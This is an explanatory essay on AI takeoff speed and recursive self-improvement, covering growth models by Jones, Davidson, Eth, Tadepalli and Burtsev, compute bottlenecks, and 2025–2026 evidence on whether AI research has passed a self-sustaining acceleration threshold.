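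The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, involved another kind of threshold. The speed and range of aircraft had been improving steadily, but aircraft could not break the speed record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace argues that someone watching the trends could have predicted a similar jump when long-range missiles arrived. AI could produce jumps like this if it improved steadily at many skills but could not do some valuable job until one last skill was good enough.

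The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a trend whose growth rate was itself increasing. Whether a surge in AI counts as a discontinuity could likewise depend on which trend a forecaster expects.

Grace found that jumps were more common in secondary features of a product than in measures of its overall performance, which gives Christiano some support. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more, but two trends are too few to show that AI progress is usually smooth. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect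 faster progress afterwards.

### Fast without a jump

A takeoff could be quick even if AI's abilities never jumped. Davidson's 2023 report assumes that they rise continuously with *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them. If effective compute grew fivefold each year, that increase would take 5.7 years. It would take four years at tenfold growth a year and two years at a hundredfold.

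Davidson expected more than fivefold growth a year during takeoff, and thought hundredfold growth was possible. Investment would rise as AI became more valuable, and AI would do more of the research. Astral Codex Ten explains that the later stages would therefore go much faster than the early ones. Davidson guessed that automating 20 per cent of the cognitive work in AI research would make the research about 1.3 times faster, and automating 40 per cent about 1.8 times faster. Both guesses are slightly higher than the simple formula gives.

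He also compared humans with chimpanzees, but his argument did not depend on a threshold. Human brains have roughly three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. A model three times larger, trained on three times as much data, needs about ten times the computing power. If that increase were enough to take AI from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks, tenfold annual growth would provide it in a year.

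Davidson estimated that, if AI reached human level by 2100, the chance of a takeoff lasting under three months was about 10 per cent, under a year 25 per cent, under three years 50 per cent, and under ten years 80 per cent. Even if progress was continuous, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at about 15 per cent.

He stressed that these figures were not robust, and they change considerably with the assumptions. When he assumed that human-level AI would need a hundred-thousandth of the computing power in his main estimate, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose to 40 per cent. When he measured takeoff by the share of AI research that AI could do, instead of the share of all cognitive work, that chance fell to 10 per cent. AI would probably automate research before most other work, so a takeoff measured this way starts earlier, when progress is still slower.

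In Davidson's 2023 model, spending grows while chips and software improve, and the results are mostly about how long takeoff would last. Later models, some of them also by Davidson, separate these factors to test whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers use them to look for a threshold at which the acceleration would sustain itself, as the chain reaction in Fermi's pile did when k passed 1.

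## When would AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A technology can help improve itself without progress speeding up. Chan and colleagues mention computer chips, which have long run the software that engineers use to design better chips. In a loop like this, each improvement makes research more productive but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is stronger. Growth economists already had a model of this balance, and most recent work on AI research builds on it.

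### Researchers and ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. In it, the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much people have already discovered:

yearly increase in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- **A** is the level of technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the model to AI and take A to be *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700 times.
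- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) allows for duplicated work and is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- **β** (beta) is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers never changes. When A has quadrupled, its yearly increase has only doubled, so its percentage growth rate has halved. AI research has already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data, each of which can be done only once.

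With a constant number of researchers, growth slows for any β above zero. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to a growing population. Better technology supported more people, some of whom became researchers. Human populations take decades to grow, but a company can start more copies of an AI system as soon as it has the computing power to run them.

### Adding AI to the research staff

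Ord works through the simplest case, in which AI does all the research and does it as well as people would. The number of AI researchers is then the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which it runs them. If computing power stays constant, doubling A doubles L. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The percentage growth rate therefore rises whenever λ is greater than β. Ord notes that this is strictly an explosion of labour, because the AI researchers become cheaper to run but never any smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

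Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, which also covers cases where people still do part of the research. They state it in *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Three of them matter here:

- **d**, the direct effect, is the percentage change in the yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency when efficiency itself is 1 per cent higher and everything else is the same. In Jones's equation, d is 1 − β.
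- **c** is the percentage rise in AI capability when algorithmic efficiency is 1 per cent higher.
- **p** is the percentage rise in the yearly efficiency gains when AI capability is 1 per cent higher.

The effect that runs through AI capability is c × p, because the second change acts on the result of the first. Acceleration sustains itself when

E = d + c × p > 1.

As an invented example, let d be 0.4 and c be 0.5. If p is 1, E is 0.9 and growth slows. If p is 1.4, E is 1.1 and growth speeds up, even though the number of people and the amount of compute stay the same.

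The sum has to exceed 1 because the growth rate is the yearly gain in A divided by the existing level of A. If A is 1 per cent higher, the yearly gain must be more than 1 per cent higher for the growth rate to rise. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, d is well below 1, and firms need more and more research to keep growth steady, so any acceleration in AI research would probably have to come from c × p.

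AI could do all AI research and still not meet the condition, because E would stay below 1 if new ideas became harder to find fast enough. So a machine able to design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. E could also pass 1 while people were still doing some of the work.

Only capabilities that help with AI research count in c and p. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at optimising algorithms and similar tasks with easily checked answers, while its usefulness to the rest of the economy grows much more slowly.

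### What happens at 1

If E stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to A to the power E − 1. The table shows the effect over ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold increase. In every row, A initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

| E | Growth rate after ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Years needed for the ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
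| 0.99 | 0.93 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 1.07 | 9.7 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 2.8 |

The effect of E depends on how far it exceeds 1, with no jump as it passes 1. Over a decade, the difference between an E of 0.99 and an E of 1.01 is about eight months, which nobody would notice without very good data. When E is 1.5, the first doubling takes about ten months and the tenth takes about two weeks.

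Mathematically, any constant E above 1 makes A reach infinity by a fixed date, but that date is 144 years away when E is 1.01 and less than three years away when E is 1.5. Similarly, an epidemic grows slowly when its reproduction number is just above 1.

E will probably not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a hundred times more efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. E could be above 1 at the start of such a spurt and well below 1 by the end. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential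 can improve only by a factor of two.

### Doublings of software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the threshold in terms of r, the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. An improvement counts as a doubling if it raises AI's output of cognitive work as much as running twice as many copies would. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours simplifies this to whether the algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

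Eth and Davidson illustrate the answer with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling allows four, and so on. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how many papers the later doublings need.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for the first | Months for the second | Months for the third |
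|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the top row, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress fizzles out. In the bottom row, the workforce grows faster, and the waiting times between doublings shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months. The middle row is the tipping point, where r is 1.

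In Jones's terms, r is λ / β, and

E − 1 = β × (r − 1)

when AI does all the research, so r and E pass 1 together. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.6 and E is 1.3.

Before AI does all the research, an r above 1 is not enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into a product of three factors: the return to research, which corresponds to r; the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in AI capability; and c. Eth and Davidson can leave out the last two because, once AI does all the work, doubling the software doubles the research workforce by definition, so those factors multiply to 1. While people still do much of the work, the product of these two factors is probably smaller. If it were 0.5, an r of 1.6 would give an overall product of 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1. Researchers can estimate r today from the work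 of human programmers, but a high estimate would indicate what might happen after full automation, and would not show that AI research has already passed the threshold.

Eth and Davidson also calculate how fast progress would be on each side of the threshold, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next ones take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days, until some limit lowers r.

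The starting speed also matters. With an r of 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, software would double 30 times in the first year. Eth and Davidson equate that to about five years of progress at the pace of early 2025. The following year would bring only about a year and a half of progress at that pace. People living through the first year could easily mistake it for a self-sustaining explosion.

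All of this assumes that r is roughly constant. In support, Eth and Davidson point to solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. They admit that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and that learning by making things differs from research. They also suggest that human reactions could hold growth close to the threshold. During the Covid pandemic, many countries tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the reproduction number near 1 for long periods. Governments might similarly slow AI research when it seemed too fast and remove the barriers when it seemed too slow.

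### When AI does only some of the tasks

Eth and Davidson's analysis starts when AI research is fully automated. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that, when AI gradually takes over research tasks while the numbers of people and chips stay the same. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, or in *efficiency*, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires enough improvement in both.

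Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. AI can do only half of the research tasks, but becomes so efficient that those tasks require no resources. All the researchers then work on the other half. If extra effort on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, research goes twice as fast, as in the formula 1 / (1 − f) in the previous section. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it goes about six times as fast. Either way, research cannot speed up further until AI can do more of the tasks.

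Suppose AI learns to do nearly every task but never becomes more efficient. The laboratory then has the equivalent of 1,100 researchers and can never exceed that, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli turns these two limits into two rates of return:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here λ and β mean the same as before. When A rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well effort on one task can replace effort on another. The efficiency return is the number of times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability return is the same figure for the ceiling that the human-only tasks impose. The lower of the two returns determines whether growth eventually speeds up or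 slows down, so both must exceed 1 for it to speed up. If η is 1, the efficiency return equals Eth and Davidson's r.

In this model, an explosion does not require full automation. The share of tasks left to people never reaches zero, but it must keep shrinking fast enough. Gradual automation is more realistic than AI taking over in a single day, and researchers can observe its speed before it is complete. But the result depends on μ and η staying constant far beyond present experience. If the last few tasks were much harder to automate than the earlier ones, μ would fall and growth would eventually slow. The model also omits the compute for experiments and training, which could become a bottleneck, and includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli's estimated ranges for both returns include values above and below 1.

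Tadepalli counts only a lasting acceleration as an explosion, whereas Cunningham and colleagues apply their condition at a single moment. A growth spurt could therefore meet their condition for a few months without being an explosion in Tadepalli's sense.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

The equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to test it, build it into a new model, train that model and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a preprint, includes this delay in a model with four parts:

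- **Gain** is how much a small rise in AI capability could increase the productivity of later research.
- **Operational closure** is the fraction of that gain which survives the development pipeline. An AI system might have excellent ideas that reviewers reject or that nobody has the compute to test.
- **Hardening** is how much harder further progress becomes after the same small rise in capability.
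- **Delay** is the time before an improvement comes back as higher research productivity, which Burtsev sets at half a year in the main scenarios.

The *recursive reproduction number* is

R = gain × closure / hardening.

Suppose a small improvement could make research 10 per cent more productive, half of that gain survives, and the improvement also makes further progress 4 per cent harder. R is then 5 / 4, or 1.25, and its effects grow from one development cycle to the next. If progress became 8 per cent harder instead, R would be about 0.6 and the effects would die away. Burtsev measures capability roughly as the logarithm of efficiency. On that scale, hardening is Jones's β, and R is λ / β when AI does all the research and every gain survives. R is therefore Eth and Davidson's r with losses in the pipeline taken into account.

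More money, chips or people would speed up progress in this model without changing R, because they speed up both the gains and the exhaustion of ideas. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that R is above 1, and progress can be slow even when it is, because the effects of improvements grow very slowly at first if R is only just above 1.

The delay limits how fast the effects can grow. However much research is under way, they can grow at a rate of at most

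ln(R) / delay

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the same as multiplying by R once per development cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects can grow at most fourfold in a year. Shortening the cycle to three months raises the limit to sixteenfold, which no number of extra researchers could achieve with the longer cycle.

Ord similarly argues that if every development cycle takes the same time, AI passes through only a finite number of generations by any given date, so its capability stays finite even if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor. A mathematical singularity requires the cycles to shrink towards zero. If they lasted six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many would fit into a year. Real cycles have some minimum length because training runs and experiments take time. Ord expects growth to stop being faster than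 exponential roughly when developers can no longer shorten the cycles.

In Burtsev's model, amplification can also end because each research paradigm has a limit, and progress gets harder without bound as AI approaches it. Eventually the growing difficulty outweighs any fixed gain, and R falls below 1. AI keeps the capability it has gained, but further improvements no longer amplify one another. A new architecture or theory could move the limit outwards and raise R again, so there might be several bursts of acceleration with slower periods between them.

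### Five scenarios

Burtsev simulated this model with no feedback and then with four strengths of gain. Capability runs from 0 (AI in 2026) to 1 (the limit of the present paradigm). Burtsev puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The table shows how many years after 2026 AI crosses each threshold. The peak values of R follow from the formula and Burtsev's assumptions.

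| Scenario | Gain | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback speeds up AI progress even when it never becomes self-amplifying. In the smooth scaling scenario, R stays far below 1, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback. With weak amplification, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, so crossing the threshold need not coincide with reaching human-level AI. In the rapid transition, AI reaches AGI and then ASI less than half a year apart, while R is still above 1.

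These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys of experts, and says that no direct measurements yet constrain the gain, the closure or the hardening. The 72-year gap also depends heavily on where ASI is placed on the scale. If ASI were at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same formula would give a gap of 32 years with no feedback. The scenarios show that what follows AGI can differ greatly even when its date differs little, but they provide no evidence about which scenario is likely.

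### Several laboratories

AI companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and sometimes use one another's models. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold through this exchange even if none of them has passed it alone.

Suppose that in each development cycle, an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. If the laboratories were isolated, a gain of 100 at one would shrink to 70 and then to 49. When they are connected, the same gain produces 70 at the first laboratory and 40 at the second, for a total of 110, and the total rises to 121 in the next cycle. The reproduction number is 0.7 for each laboratory alone and 1.1 for the pair.

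For larger groups, Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix with a row and a column for each laboratory. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's *spectral radius*, the factor by which the total eventually grows in each cycle if we ignore differences in timing. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of three such laboratories went from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, although its research effort was a fifth below the reference level. Three more secretive laboratories, one of them exactly at the threshold by itself, took 6.1 years. These parameters are illustrative too, but the basic result holds as long as there is enough exchange between laboratories. A company could therefore correctly measure its own feedback as below 1 and still be part of an industry that had passed the threshold.

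### Loops through money and chips

The conditions above hold the supply of chips constant. But more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can run inside a single company long before AI has a visible effect on a whole economy.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, combines this economic loop with a technological one between fields of research. Better software can speed up chip design, for example, and better chips can speed up software research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops overcomes diminishing returns to ideas, so loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth alone can cause it together. In an invented case, if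 the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through spending add 0.4, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. The mathematics resembles that of Burtsev's laboratories, with kinds of technology and capital in place of companies.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. It reached a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result, provided that AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so the six-year figure does not predict when that automation might happen.

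According to 80,000 Hours, there is stronger evidence for the loop through chips than for the loop through algorithms. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18 times, while the computing power of a chip rose about a million times, so power doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment. But the chip loop is slower, because companies have to build factories, data centres and power stations. 80,000 Hours describes an algorithmic explosion as taking 3 to 12 months, and a takeoff driven mainly by chips and robots as taking 5 to 20 years.

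Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration therefore depends partly on what we hold constant. With a fixed stock of chips, E might be 0.9 and progress would slow down. If revenue from the same AI systems paid for more chips, the combined value for both loops might exceed 1, and progress would speed up over the years it takes to build those chips.

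## Is AI research past that threshold, and could anyone tell?

A September 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI research has not passed this threshold, although changing one disputed number could reverse that result. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They estimate that AI research would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made research at least 15 per cent more productive, and that the actual effect is about 9 per cent.

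### Where the two percentages come from

Acceleration sustains itself when three factors multiply to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimated two of them and worked out how large the third would have to be.

For the *return to research*, they note that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs, staff and chips. When efficiency and inputs both grow at steady rates, the return is the ratio of those rates, here ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

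They estimate the *effect of efficiency on capability* from the record of past models. The ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points per factor of e. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

That leaves the *effect of capability on research*, which must be more than

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or 15 per cent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic, which develops both, would therefore have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

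To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive.

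### How far to trust the result

Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would imply only 4 per cent per point. The fourfold figure is also for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it measures how much faster people work. Research as a whole speeds up less, because it also needs computing power.

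The 9 per cent is also an average, and the effect has probably been rising. If the first eight points made research 1.25 times as productive and the last eight made it 3.2 times as productive, the total would still be fourfold, but the gain over the last eight points would be about 15 per cent per point. Anthropic could then be at the threshold now, even though the average for the whole period is well below it.

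The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and the table shows what each would imply if nothing else in the calibration changed.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1 | 15% |
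| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent is enough. But that estimate fits poorly with the rest of the model. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while training compute grew four- to fivefold, the ECI should rise by about 25 points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16. Anthropic's training compute may have grown more slowly than this assumes, so the comparison casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it.

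The growth of research inputs is uncertain too, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

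Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the effect of capability, without surveys. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. Multiplying that share by the extra work each AI researcher does per ECI point gives the effect of one point. Earlier studies suggest the extra work is between 15 and 30 per cent. Even at 30 per cent, the company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. If it spent a tenth, one ECI point would be worth only 1.5 to 3 per cent. This evidence also puts AI research below the threshold, but it is weak because the 15 to 30 per cent range combines two older studies of different tasks and models.

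### Experiments and computing power

A *bottleneck* is an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow. For AI research, the most disputed one is the computing power needed for experiments. AI could supply a huge number of ideas, but testing them takes compute. More careful researchers might design better tests and need fewer of them, so labour could replace some of the compute. If it cannot, a fixed stock of chips eventually caps the research effort, and acceleration could last only if new ideas became *easier* to find as the technology advanced.

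Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. They estimated that when its relative price falls by 1 per cent, a company uses about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. Any figure above 1 means that labour and compute can largely replace each other, so on this estimate compute would not be a bottleneck.

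They then repeated the analysis for large experiments, close in size to the company's best models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became *more* expensive relative to wages. The estimate fell to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which is the quantity the second version is about. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The one-third figure is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that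 in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without various innovations, and found that most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. When combined, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7 times.

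The large gains came from changes that help big models more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

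On this account, some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms is really growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability doesn't change at all. An AI system that improved algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would soon reach this limit.

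There are two reasons for caution. First, Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model, so their figures for large scales are long extrapolations. Second, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of compute, human or AI, might instead look for methods that work well in small training runs.

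### Data, easy gains and human review

Claims about data rest mostly on argument so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering out bad text and removing duplicates each work only once. The tasks and examples used later in training are a more promising source of further gains, since AI systems may be able to produce them. Others argue that better algorithms mostly reduce the amount of data a model needs, which would make a data shortage less likely.

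METR directly measured AI agents using up the easy gains when it had them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. This is what one would expect if agents try the obvious ideas quickly and then get stuck. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and the estimate of human costs comes from interviews.

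AI's skills are also uneven across the tasks of AI research. Recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. Researchers have long regarded choosing what to try next as a human strength, but that advantage may be shrinking. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. If AI improves mainly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, the ECI could rise while the hardest parts of research stayed as slow as before.

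People can be a bottleneck even when AI writes most of the code. At Anthropic, code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code had become the main constraint by June 2026. In Burtsev's terms, this bottleneck lowers operational closure, the fraction of a potential gain that survives the development process.

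### Why a bottleneck could allow a burst first

A bottleneck does not limit research right away. Suppose research needs labour and experiments equally, and neither can easily replace the other. AI multiplies the labour while the number of experiments stays the same. The table uses a standard formula for this case, where research effort is 2 / (1/labour + 1/experiments).

| Labour, as a multiple of today's | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
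|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort, as a multiple of today's | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Extra effort from 1% more labour | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The bottom row describes one link in the feedback loop. At the start, this link might be strong enough for E, the total strength of the feedback, to exceed 1. By the time labour has grown tenfold, the link has lost more than four-fifths of its strength, and E has probably fallen below 1. Researchers would see progress speed up noticeably and then slow again, even with no loss of chips or staff. Using up the easy gains would have the same effect.

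A burst could restart if more chips arrived or if AI learned to do the limiting task. Even a short burst could matter a great deal, since it might give Anthropic or OpenAI several years' worth of progress. Evidence of a bottleneck therefore counts more against a long acceleration than against a short one.

### Signs from 2025 and 2026

At the end of November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that AI progress showed no inflection point and that no system had ever kept improving itself without human direction. Its latest data point was OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, so the claim predates all the 2026 figures below. Its main graph was also a poor test because it used a known scaling law to predict performance from the growth in training compute. This method produces a smooth line regardless of what AI systems contribute to research.

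El Louadi also compared spending with results. Research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This rising cost per improvement is what one would expect below the threshold. But gains must shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 per cent, so MMLU exaggerates the slowdown.

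In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figures use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

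Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

Even an accurate figure would not show how much faster research has become. Suppose human time were the only limit on research. If the 26 per cent took no human time and AI saved no time elsewhere, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time needed for the 64 per cent or so at AL3, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. The index doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also measures how much AI does, whereas the threshold depends on how much more research gets done when AI improves a little.

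Measures of the overall pace have changed much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The ECI has also stayed close to the trend it has followed since 2024.

Steady progress is informative because the inputs have been growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, growing inputs raise the growth rate of efficiency, while ideas getting harder to find lowers it. The growth rate can stay constant only if these effects balance, which requires E to be well below 1. For example, suppose staff and chips triple every year, efficiency also triples in the first year, and duplicated work halves the effect of extra inputs (λ = 0.5).

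| E | Growth rate after one year, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 |

If AI research had been at or above the threshold for a year while its inputs kept tripling, algorithms should have begun to improve noticeably faster. The ECI would show only part of this, because it also reflects growth in training compute. If compute kept growing at its usual four- to fivefold a year, an E of 1 would make the index rise about 30 per cent faster than before. That change should become visible within a year or two, but it would be easy to miss in a few months of data. The trend is therefore evidence against AI research having passed the threshold long ago, but only weak evidence about the summer of 2026.

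### Crossing without noticing

The table also shows how hard it would be to detect AI research crossing the threshold. Growth speeds up by 50 per cent when E is 0.9 and by 70 per cent when E is 1, and no measurement of AI capability is precise enough to tell these apart reliably.

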